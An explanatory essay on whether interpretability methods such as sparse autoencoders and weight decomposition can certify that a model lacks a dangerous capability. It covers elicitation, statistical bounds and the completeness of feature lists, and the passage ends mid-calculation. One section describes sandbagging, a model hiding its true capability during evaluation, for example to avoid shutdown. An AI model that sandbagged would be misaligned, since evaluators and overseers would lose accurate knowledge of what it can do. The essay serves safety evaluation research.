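# Can interpretability certify that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability?

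## What a claim of absence says, and what can be inspected

Companies that build large AI models, and the outside evaluators who test them, sometimes have to state that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as help design a weapon. A claim of absence is a statement that a model cannot do a given thing under stated conditions of access, effort and tools. Evaluators usually support such claims with behavioural tests, in which they give the model tasks and record that it fails.

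Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, is another possible source of evidence. A developer can read every number in its own network, and some researchers hope to turn those numbers into a complete list of what the model represents, so that a missing item would show that the model lacks an ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a paper on systems that covertly pursue their own goals, says in a footnote that arguments for inability typically rest on capability tests but could in theory rest on an understanding of the system.

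### Filling in the claim

The claim "this model cannot give a novice working help with a dangerous task" is untestable as written, because "novice", "help" and "cannot" can each mean several things.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs special safeguards, settles some of them. The policy is still the foundation of the company's approach, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). A model reaches the lower of its two biological and chemical thresholds when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help has to exceed what that person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold and gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an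 example of a basic background. It sets a separate threshold for teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model reaches that threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit if the best AI models available were those of 2023.

How much a system adds depends on the baseline. A system that merely matches the models of 2023 adds nothing relative to them, but it might add a good deal relative to the tools of 2021.

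A claim of absence also depends on the user's access to the model. A user may reach the model through a company's website, with filters on what goes in and comes out, or may hold the weights, the learned numbers that define the network. Someone who holds the weights can remove refusals and fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses "inability" only for what a system cannot do even without safeguards, and calls an argument that depends on safeguards a "control" argument. A claim that depends on a filter no longer holds once somebody copies the weights. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, use tools and retry), and adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights.

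A claim of absence also depends on the effort put into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capability by prompting, training or other means. How much effort an evaluator needs to make depends on whom the claim is about. Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough for unsophisticated attackers. For the most capable attackers, they want repeated rounds of prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding until the gains stop. Even that may not match what a state could elicit if it had, say, a private database of software vulnerabilities to train on. A result can also become outdated, because elicitation techniques improve after the test. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model.

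A claim of absence should also specify the tools and documents available. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. An inexperienced programmer might produce malware with a model that could not produce any by itself. A claim about what that programmer can do concerns the person and the model together, so it must also include any search engine or textbook the person can use.

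With all this filled in, the claim might be that people with an undergraduate science degree, web search and 200 hours to spend will complete the task with the model's help at most one percentage point more often than similar people using the tools of 2021. The claim would cover the next twelve months and only people who reach the model solely through its public interface and cannot fine-tune it, and the evaluator would hold it with 95% confidence. This is clumsy, but someone could show it to be false. If any condition changes, it becomes a different claim, and the old evidence may not apply to it.

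Harding and Sharadin attribute to most practitioners the view that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions (a prompt, a sampling method, a set of tools). On this view, claiming that a model lacks the capability means claiming that it fails under every such set. No finite number of failures can establish that, though one good demonstration is enough to show that the capability is present. Stating the conditions narrows the claim to a range that an evaluator has some chance of covering.

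### Proof, bound and judgement

An evaluator can put forward the filled-in claim as a proof, as a statistical bound or as a reasoned judgement.

A proof of absence would have to show that no input the conditions allow leads to a dangerous output, meaning one that counts as working help. The allowed inputs include every prompt a user could type, so nobody can check them one by one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of unsolved research problems, lists proving absence without such checks as an open question. A proof would also need a formal definition of dangerous outputs, which "working help" does not provide.

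Absence is also hard to prove because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Unless the sampling rule excludes unlikely words, every possible text has at least a tiny probability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. It would eventually produce any recipe, yet hardly anyone would credit it with an ability. A provable claim of absence therefore has to either bound the probability of a dangerous output or specify a sampling rule that prevents one from occurring by chance.

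A statistical bound starts from a count of failures. Suppose the evaluator makes $K$ independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were $p$, a clean run would have probability $(1-p)^K$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that the run leaves standing at 95% confidence, and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the answer is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{K}.$$

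*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning, uses this rule to define the problems a model cannot solve. A problem counts as unsolvable if the model has no successes in 128 samples, which puts its success rate below roughly 0.023. That cut-off seems sensible for a mathematics problem but is far too loose for a weapon, because a user who makes 100 attempts at a success rate of 0.023 has about a 90% chance of at least one success. The evaluator needs some 30,000 attempts without a success to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. Even then, the bound covers only the kind of attempt the evaluator sampled, and an attacker can try another kind.

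A reasoned judgement is a conclusion drawn from whatever evidence there is, without a number attached. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because they thought a number would suggest more rigour than present methods have. They wrote a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When a company announces that a model "cannot" do something, the claim could rest on a proof, a bound or a judgement, and readers have to check which of these the evidence supports.

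### Capability, knowledge and propensity

Capability means what a model can do when someone competently tries to get it to do it. People often confuse capability with two other things, and each confusion undermines a claim of absence in a different way.

A model can know about a dangerous subject without being able to help someone act on it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) warns that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. The same distinction applies to weapons. A model needs some knowledge of nerve agents to recognise a question about them and decline it, so finding that knowledge inside the network does not show that the model could help someone fix a failed synthesis. Evaluators still use knowledge as a proxy for capability. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out standard forms of argument for AI safety, gives scoring above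 50% on questions related to bioweapon development as an example of a harmless proxy task. A very low score on such a test is decent evidence against the capability, but a high score does not establish it, because a novice's difficulty may lie in the laboratory work.

The other is propensity, what a model tends to do. *Safety Cases* illustrates the difference with a robber and a diamond. An infant will not steal the diamond because it cannot walk; an honest adult will not steal it either, but could. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is

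$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's level, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A higher level never hurts. For a propensity such as caution, too much can be as harmful as too little, so they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit $b_l$ and one falling at an upper limit $b_u$:

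$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

with $A$ a constant that makes the peak equal to 1. An agent choosing between a sure ten dollars and various gambles does badly if it is reckless and badly if it is paralysed.

A model may therefore fail a test because it lacks the ability or because it lacks the inclination. In one of their examples, a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate is likely to do poorly at persuasion tasks. An evaluator who concludes that it "cannot persuade" has mistaken reluctance for inability, and a user may be able to undo that reluctance with a prompt or a little training.

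Sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capability during evaluation, is the worst case of this. Goemans and colleagues describe it as deliberate underperformance for strategic reasons, such as avoiding shutdown. OpenAI defines it by its effect, as answers under evaluation that differ significantly from performance under real conditions.

Red-teaming is the usual way to avoid mistaking a model's reluctance for inability. Testers act as attackers and try to get the model to produce the forbidden result. But they see only the model's inputs and outputs, and an unwilling model may produce the same transcript as one that lacks the capability.

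### Present in the system, absent in the bare model

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which takes in a list of text fragments and returns a score for each fragment that might come next. A model defined this way cannot write a sentence without a separate procedure that uses the scores to choose fragments. Prompts, search tools and programs that run the model's code are background conditions, and the assembled system can have an ability that the function lacks.

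A system's success at a task is not always evidence that the model has the relevant capability. If a user tells the model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct answer doesn't show that the model can add. The same problem arises in a weapons test if the user supplies a document containing the complete recipe. The relevant comparison is between how far the user gets with the document and the model and how far the user gets with the document alone.

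Other cases are harder to classify. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes a model that can add, and that can multiply once the prompt explains and demonstrates how to multiply using addition. The survey leaves open whether the prompt revealed an existing capability or gave the model a new one. The distinction hardly matters for judging danger, because the user gets the answer either way.

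The survey describes one view on which a model has a capability if it contains a circuit (a connected part of the network) that performs the operation, even if that circuit is never active. An inspector who holds this view may correctly report that a model has no multiplication circuit, even though a user can get it to multiply by giving it a page of instructions. To show that the system cannot multiply, the inspector would also have to rule out parts from which a user could assemble the skill.

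Fine-tuning raises the same problem. A few hundred examples may teach a model the one step it lacked for a task it could otherwise do. The standard argument in *Safety Cases* therefore requires that a model fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on demonstrations of them, and that it continue to fail as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. But the claim has to limit how much data and computing power the user has, because with unlimited amounts of both the user is training a new model, and no claim about the old one could hold.

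### Activations and features

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. The last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one token, and in a large model it may have thousands of entries. Researchers often take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

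Single entries in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. The working assumption of much interpretability research is that directions do. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. If features 1, 2 and so on have directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$ and strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum

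$$x = s_1 W_1 + s_2 W_2 + \dots$$

The definition of a feature is less settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers defining features as properties that people can understand, but notes that this could exclude regularities a network uses that no human has noticed, such as one in chemistry. It tentatively favours defining them as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit of its own. The problem with the first definition matters for a claim of absence because a dangerous skill might rely on features that nobody has named.

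A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a layer uses such overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with five features in a plane, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbour gives 0.31, and a reading along either of the two far corners gives −0.81. The network can set negative readings to zero, but it has to filter out the false readings of 0.31 or work despite them. The arrangement is useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, because otherwise the false readings add up.

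### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition makes it hard to read features directly from a model's activations. The most common tool for separating the features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a dictionary. The dictionary is the set of feature directions the SAE has learned, and it has many more entries than the activation has numbers.

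The version that Templeton and colleagues use has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes a strength for each entry $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. The decoder adds up the dictionary directions $d_i$ in proportion to those strengths, plus a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

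Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss small on average over a great many activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active entry, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the direction, the SAE could shrink the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. Other designs enforce sparsity differently. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies one that keeps the $k$ largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

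The part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, $x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error. It is a vector, with a direction as well as a size. Researchers usually summarise the size as the share of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A share of 1 means perfect reconstruction. A share of 0 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the mean every time.

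For example, suppose the activation is $x = (5, 4, 2, 1)$, the constants $b_i$ and $c$ are zero, and three dictionary entries are active.

| Entry | Encoder weights | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75, 0, 0) | 5 − 3 = 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25, 0, 0) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |

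Entries 1 and 2 overlap, which is why the encoder weights for entry 1 subtract part of the second number. The contributions add up to $\hat{x} = (5, 4, 2, 0)$, and the reconstruction error is $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. Its squared length is 1, against 46 for the whole activation, so with a mean of zero the SAE explains about 98% of this vector. The loss is $1 + 9\lambda$. (A trained SAE would settle on slightly lower strengths, since the penalty rewards them.)

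The missing 2% is the entire fourth coordinate. If a later layer reads only that coordinate, the reconstruction has lost all the information that layer uses. Adding a dictionary entry that points along it would not always help. At strength $f$, the new entry would give a loss of $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, or at $f = 0$ when $\lambda$ is 2 or more, which leaves the entry switched off. The penalty $\lambda f$, which keeps the list readable, therefore also removes weak signals from it.

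A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect one property. It is often just a weighted sum of the activation's entries compared with a cut-off. Training it requires labelled examples with and without the property, so the researcher must know beforehand what to look for. An SAE needs no labels, but its entries come without names, so researchers have to work out what each entry stands for from the texts that activate it and from how the model's output changes when they adjust that entry's strength.

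## The argument from listing every feature

If an SAE's dictionary held every feature in the model, an inspector could read through it, find nothing dangerous and conclude that the model lacked the dangerous capability. Researchers call this enumerative safety.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed that a complete list of a model's features would provide a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". A universal quantifier means "for every" in logic, so an inspector with such a list could make statements about all the parts of a network, including parts that no test had exercised. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and it was unclear to them how anyone could show this. They thought a complete list would be a significant step towards saying that certain circuits do not exist, and that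 it might also expose problems nobody had known to look for.

Superposition, in which features share neurons (the single units of a layer), makes it hard to list every feature. Without it, each feature could have its own neuron, and a list of neurons would be a list of features. Elhage's team found superposition easy to remove from toy networks, but expected that removing it from a large model would greatly reduce the model's performance. Researchers can instead use an SAE to look for the directions that represent features in a trained model, without changing the model, but they don't know in advance how many there are to find.

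A year later, one of these researchers returned to the idea more cautiously in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). Olah pointed out that machine learning normally considers average performance over some range of inputs, whereas a claim like "a model will never lie" is about the worst case, on inputs unlike any in the test. A complete set of features might help cover all of a model's behaviour, but Olah called this "a vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working.

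### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The model computes with features.
2. The list contains every feature the model has.
3. Each label is right on all inputs, including unusual ones.
4. A model with the dangerous capability must have a feature or circuit that an inspector can identify as dangerous.
5. Nothing on the list is dangerous.
6. Therefore the model lacks the capability.

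Let $F$ be the set of features in the model, $L$ the list, $D(f)$ the statement that feature $f$ is dangerous, and $C$ the statement that the model has the capability. Then the core of the argument is

$$F \subseteq L, \qquad \forall f \in L:\ \neg D(f), \qquad C \Rightarrow \exists f \in F:\ D(f),$$

from which $\neg C$ follows. The logic is valid, so any weakness must be in the premises.

A model computes with features if every mechanism in it breaks down into directions in activation space, each with a particular job. The online essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats the assumption that models work this way as a strong claim, and therefore vulnerable to counter-evidence. Models could also store information in other ways. Elhage and colleagues describe a code that packs two numbers into one, so that 0.7 and 0.4 become 0.74. An inspector who found the direction carrying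 0.74 would still have to work out that it held two quantities. Elhage and colleagues doubt that models use such codes widely, because most of a network's arithmetic is linear and the model would have to unpack the numbers before using them. A large error in reconstructing the model's activations from a dictionary of features would be a reason to look harder, although the dictionary might just be too small.

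Researchers can test the premise that the list is complete more directly than the others. They can look for concepts that the model demonstrably uses but the list lacks, and measure how much of each activation the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

The labels matter because the inspector judges danger by reading them. Templeton and colleagues checked some of their labels for features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by showing a second model texts that activated a feature and asking it to score how well the label fitted. This tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but not whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, or what else might activate it on stranger text. Their largest dictionary has about 34 million features, of which some 12 million were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. Even a small error rate matters at this scale.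 If one in a thousand of those active features had the wrong label, 12,000 labels would be wrong. Tests with unusual inputs, chosen to activate a feature for the wrong reason, would help check whether the labels are accurate.

The argument also assumes that a dangerous capability needs a recognisable feature or circuit. A better dictionary would not make this premise true, unlike the others. An evaluator can test it by trying to draw out the capability, through prompting and training, from a model whose feature list shows no sign of it. If this succeeds and the list is complete and correctly labelled, the premise is false.

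### Dangerous abilities made of harmless parts

Suppose a model can help a novice recover from a failed synthesis. It might do this by combining ordinary chemistry, the ability to keep a plan's steps in order, and some skill at diagnosing problems from a description. Students use the same abilities in teaching laboratories, and the model would have learned them from textbooks and repair manuals. In the list of features, an inspector would find correctly labelled entries for solvents, sequences of steps and error reports, but none for weapons.

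*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), a long online critique, gives as its main objection to enumerative safety that harmless features can combine into dangerous abilities. It compares features to atoms, whose individual dangers are a poor guide to the danger of the molecules they form. On this view, a model is dangerous because of high-level abilities such as hacking or situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Situational awareness probably draws on features for the date, the model's location and what its users need. None of these is alarming, and removing them would make the model less useful.

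A complete and correct list of the features in a layer can still miss an ability. Olah describes a vision model with a dog-head detector in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer just before it. Together, the earlier detectors predict a dog's head very accurately, so their layer holds nearly everything needed to recognise one, but its list would have no "dog head" entry. An inspector could find that entry in the next layer, but a skill that a model assembles over many steps of written reasoning may never have an entry in any layer.

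Checking combinations of features as well as single ones is impractical. Twelve million features form about 70 trillion pairs, and the synthesis example needs at least three parts working together. Even if someone could check every combination, they would have to know what each one does when the model runs to tell which were dangerous.

The premise seems more plausible when a capability depends on a rare piece of knowledge. If a task requires one unpublished fact and the model has no trace of it, the model alone cannot supply that fact, but a user may be able to. The 2023 critique gives the example of a system that follows a recipe book. Part of the skill is in the book, so no inspection of the network could find that part.

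Chemists can predict a good deal about a molecule if they know its bonds as well as its atoms. So the atom comparison defeats an argument that uses a list of features alone, but a list that also included the connections between features might do better.

### Representing a danger and being able to cause it

A list can also make a harmless model look dangerous. Templeton and colleagues found features related to dangerous content, including the production of bioweapons. Their caution that knowing about lies is different from lying applies to these features too. Their features for security vulnerabilities, for example, are active both on code containing a vulnerability and on abstract discussion of vulnerabilities. A model needs something like these features to review code and warn a programmer, but they might also be active while it writes an attack. The 2023 critique gives a similar example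 of a hypothetical unit that responds to pictures of guns, which could mean that the system is dangerous or merely that it can recognise a gun.

Researchers can also turn a feature up and see how the model's output changes. Templeton's team did this with safety-relevant features and found that they influence the output in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the model uses those features, but it isn't evidence that instructions written with a feature turned up would work in a laboratory.

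If a feature counts as dangerous whenever it represents something dangerous, the premise that nothing on the list is dangerous will be false for almost any model trained on a wide range of text. Elhage and colleagues conceded this in a footnote to their original proposal. They wrote that saying a model has no "deceptive behaviour" feature "isn't quite what we want", because a model that represents the world will also represent its unsavoury parts. They suggested the subtler claim that the deceptive-behaviour features take no part in certain circuits. For a nerve agent, the claim might be that the features representing it feed into the circuits that recognise and decline a request but not into those that plan a procedure.

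This claim is better but much harder to establish. The inspector now needs a complete account of both the features and the connections between them. General-purpose circuits make that account difficult to read. A circuit that orders steps for bread, furniture and software presumably works on whatever subject the earlier layers supply, so the model doesn't need a separate "nerve agent planning" circuit that the inspector could find or rule out.

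### Features of the data or features of the model

A more technical criticism is that the list may contain the wrong kind of feature. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that methods that use only one layer's activations will tend to find features of the activations, which describe patterns in the data. Researchers want features of the model, which are the units its computation uses. The post supports this argument with small invented examples.

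In one of them, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four entries could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", or it could learn the four combinations. If the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles, a blue square has length $\sqrt{2}$. Under the sparsity penalty of a standard SAE, a single "blue square" entry then adds $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ to the loss, while a "blue" entry and a "square" entry together add $2\lambda$. Training therefore favours the combinations, although the model uses the parts. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, however, the combinations would need nine active entries and the parts only six, so training would favour the parts. In both cases, training favours the sparser description, regardless of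 how the later layers use the activations.

In another example, a layer uses ten neurons to approximate $x^2$. The next layer reads only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the one that holds the answer. The activations don't distinguish it from other directions, so an SAE will probably return several others instead. In a larger version, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions at once, and each neuron helps compute twenty of them on average. The directions an SAE finds in this version may look fairly meaningful because they cluster around real tasks, but they may still not be the ones the model uses.

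An SAE could also make the opposite error, by finding structure in the data that the model never uses. For example, two inputs to a model may always lie on a complicated curve, while the model treats them as unrelated. The SAE could then find features that trace the curve.

For a claim of absence, these errors are not equally serious. An entry that the model doesn't use wastes the inspector's time, but a researcher can often detect it by changing its strength and seeing that the output stays the same. A feature that the model uses but the list lacks is worse, because there is no entry to test in this way. The colour-and-shape case is somewhere in between. One commenter on the post replied that "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so the list still shows that the model represents redness. That seems right if the inspector only wants to know whether some knowledge is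 present. It is less reassuring for a claim about circuits, because someone who divides the activations in the wrong places will also misdescribe how the features connect.

The post's writers agreed in the same discussion that their argument was not conclusive. The toy examples don't establish how often real dictionaries go wrong in these ways, but they do show that a list could be easy to read and rebuild activations well without being a list of the model's own parts.

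### Families of features

Even a correct list might be too long for people to read. Olah argues that features tend to come in families, which would shorten the task. Some language models, for example, appear to have neurons for a given token in a given language. An inspector who understood the two variables, token and language, would understand the whole family. With 1,000 tokens and 50 languages, one rule would replace 50,000 entries. Connections between features may organise them further. In vision networks built with separate branches, similar neurons gather in the same branch, and a small experiment found the same grouping in a network without branches. Olah expects language models to have comparable structure, hidden by superposition.

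This would make a model easier to understand, but it would help less with proving that the model lacks a capability. An inspector who accepts the rule for a family has not examined each member, and one member could behave differently from the rest. Somebody would still have to check for exceptions, perhaps with another AI system. Olah considers using AI this way a real possibility but worries about relying on AI to audit the safety of AI.

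### Decomposing the weights

If activations are a poor guide to the model's own parts, an obvious alternative is to study the weights, since they define the computation. Methods for decomposing weights have advanced quickly from a very low base. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) worked with toy models slightly larger than earlier methods could handle. Less than a year later, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a small but complete language model.

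They split each weight matrix $W$, the table of numbers that turns one list of activations into the next, into simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Piece $c$ measures how far the incoming activation extends along the direction $v_c$ and outputs a proportional amount of $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is the original matrix minus the sum of the pieces, so the inventory covers the whole matrix, though some of it may end up in the remainder.

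A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers down so that few pieces count as important. It also requires that the model's output stay nearly the same when each piece is multiplied by any factor from $g_c$ to 1. A piece with importance 0 can therefore be weakened or removed, alone or along with others, with little effect on the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

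This requirement makes the method relevant to universal claims. Without it, a method could invent a separate piece for each training text that reproduced the model's output on that text alone. The result would be a lookup table that revealed nothing about how the model works. If unimportant pieces can be kept or removed in any combination, an explanation of the model's output on one text remains true when someone adds the explanation for another, and explanations of single cases could in principle build up into an account of the whole model.

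The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, and the decomposition left out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and back. The model used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 at any one token. Bushnaq and colleagues found a recognisable role for most of the pieces they examined. However, the reconstruction predicted text less well than the original model. With all the pieces in place and only the remainder missing, it did as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the important pieces, it did as well as the original had after between 8% and 12%.

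The search for damaging combinations gave a worse result. Bushnaq's team measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can change the output drastically. The researchers don't think complete robustness is necessary, because an extensive search can exploit random noise in pieces the model isn't really using. But they don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single cases into a general one, or whether their decomposition has enough.

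The method also depends on data, because it estimates importance on samples of text. If no sample activates a mechanism, training is unlikely to separate it from the rest, and a rare dangerous skill might depend on such a mechanism. A proof from the decomposed weights would therefore still need some other way to cover unusual inputs.

Larger models have so far required compromises. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to a single weight matrix in each of three models, the largest of which, Qwen-3-8B, has about eight billion parameters. They trained the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output, which is easier than working back from the output of the whole model, and tied each piece to a feature of the activations. To test whether the pieces were meaningful, they asked a language model to find the odd one out among five texts, four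 on which a piece was active and one that belonged to another piece. For pieces from the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 20%, the same as guessing, for pieces from the earlier method.

That improves legibility, but Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because they found it had mixed or negative effects. Their pieces may help researchers study how a model does something, but they offer less support for a claim about everything it does. Apollo's criticism may also apply to these pieces, because they depend partly on features of the activations.

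A network's neurons already form a complete list, though not necessarily a readable one. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons are more readable than earlier work assumed and rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. They used neurons to detect harmful text without training a dictionary, though this usually worked less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons might remove much of the difficulty of making a complete list, but it doesn't solve the problem of harmless parts. It may make that problem worse, because they also find that models spread individual facts over many neurons.

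Two of the leading industrial teams have turned to other goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The main long-term aim of Anthropic's team had been to decompose models fully, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One example is monitoring a model's internal activations for misbehaviour that its written reasoning does not reveal.

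## Checking the list for missing features

The most direct test of a dictionary's completeness is to choose concepts the model demonstrably knows and look for their features. If any of these features is missing, the dictionary is incomplete. Finding them all would be less conclusive, because the dictionary may still lack features that nobody thought to look for.

### Concepts the model knows

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. To find the feature for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that were most active on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it, and a person judged whether any of the explanations picked out the concept. An explanation that mentioned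 Feynman especially was just specific enough to count, but one about mid-20th-century physicists in general wasn't, even if it gave Feynman as an example.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet when Templeton's team searched the largest dictionary, it found features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs and none for the other 13 or so.

The 60% figure is rough. The test would miss a borough whose feature was only the sixth most active or was poorly explained. But boroughs are easy cases, because people write about them a lot and an evaluator would think to check them. Coverage of obscure subjects is probably worse.

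Artificial data allow a stricter test, because the researchers know every feature in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding up about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. They gave each SAE 3,200 entries and set it to use about 20 at once, so it had the right size and sparsity. In the more realistic version, the most common directions were active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each activation, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions the SAEs recovered were common ones.

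SAEs can also miss directions that aren't rare. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, a close variant that fixes only the average number of active entries, recovered 3 out of 3,200. Checking whether the entries had readable labels would not have revealed this failure. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models with some parts held at or near their random starting values, and these scored 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for SAEs trained normally. An inspector could therefore read through a dictionary of sensible-looking entries without learning how many of the model's own features it contains.

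### How rare a concept can be

Frequency mattered in Claude 3 Sonnet too. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had features, but rarely mentioned ones did not. The counts were imperfect because a search for "lead" also finds the verb, but the frequency at which features began to appear was similar in all four categories.

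That frequency depended on the number of live features. Templeton's team called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and larger dictionaries had a higher proportion of dead features.

| Dictionary entries | Dead | Live | Frequency giving a concept an even chance of its own feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | roughly 1 in 1 million tokens |
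| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | roughly 1 in 3 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | roughly 1 in 12 million tokens |

They found that a concept is more likely than not to have its own feature once its frequency exceeds roughly one over the number of live features, though the measured thresholds were slightly lower. The last column follows from this rule. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens, for instance, needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

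Some "dead" features may just be rare. A feature for something that occurs once in a hundred million tokens has about a 90% chance of never being active in a sample of ten million. Evaluators who discard dead features to shorten the list could lose the rare knowledge they most need to find.

The cost of a larger dictionary rises quickly. Templeton and colleagues assume that an SAE has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, so the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of features. The computing power needed is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and the number of steps grows with the data. Going from 12 million live features to a billion therefore requires

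$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 83$$

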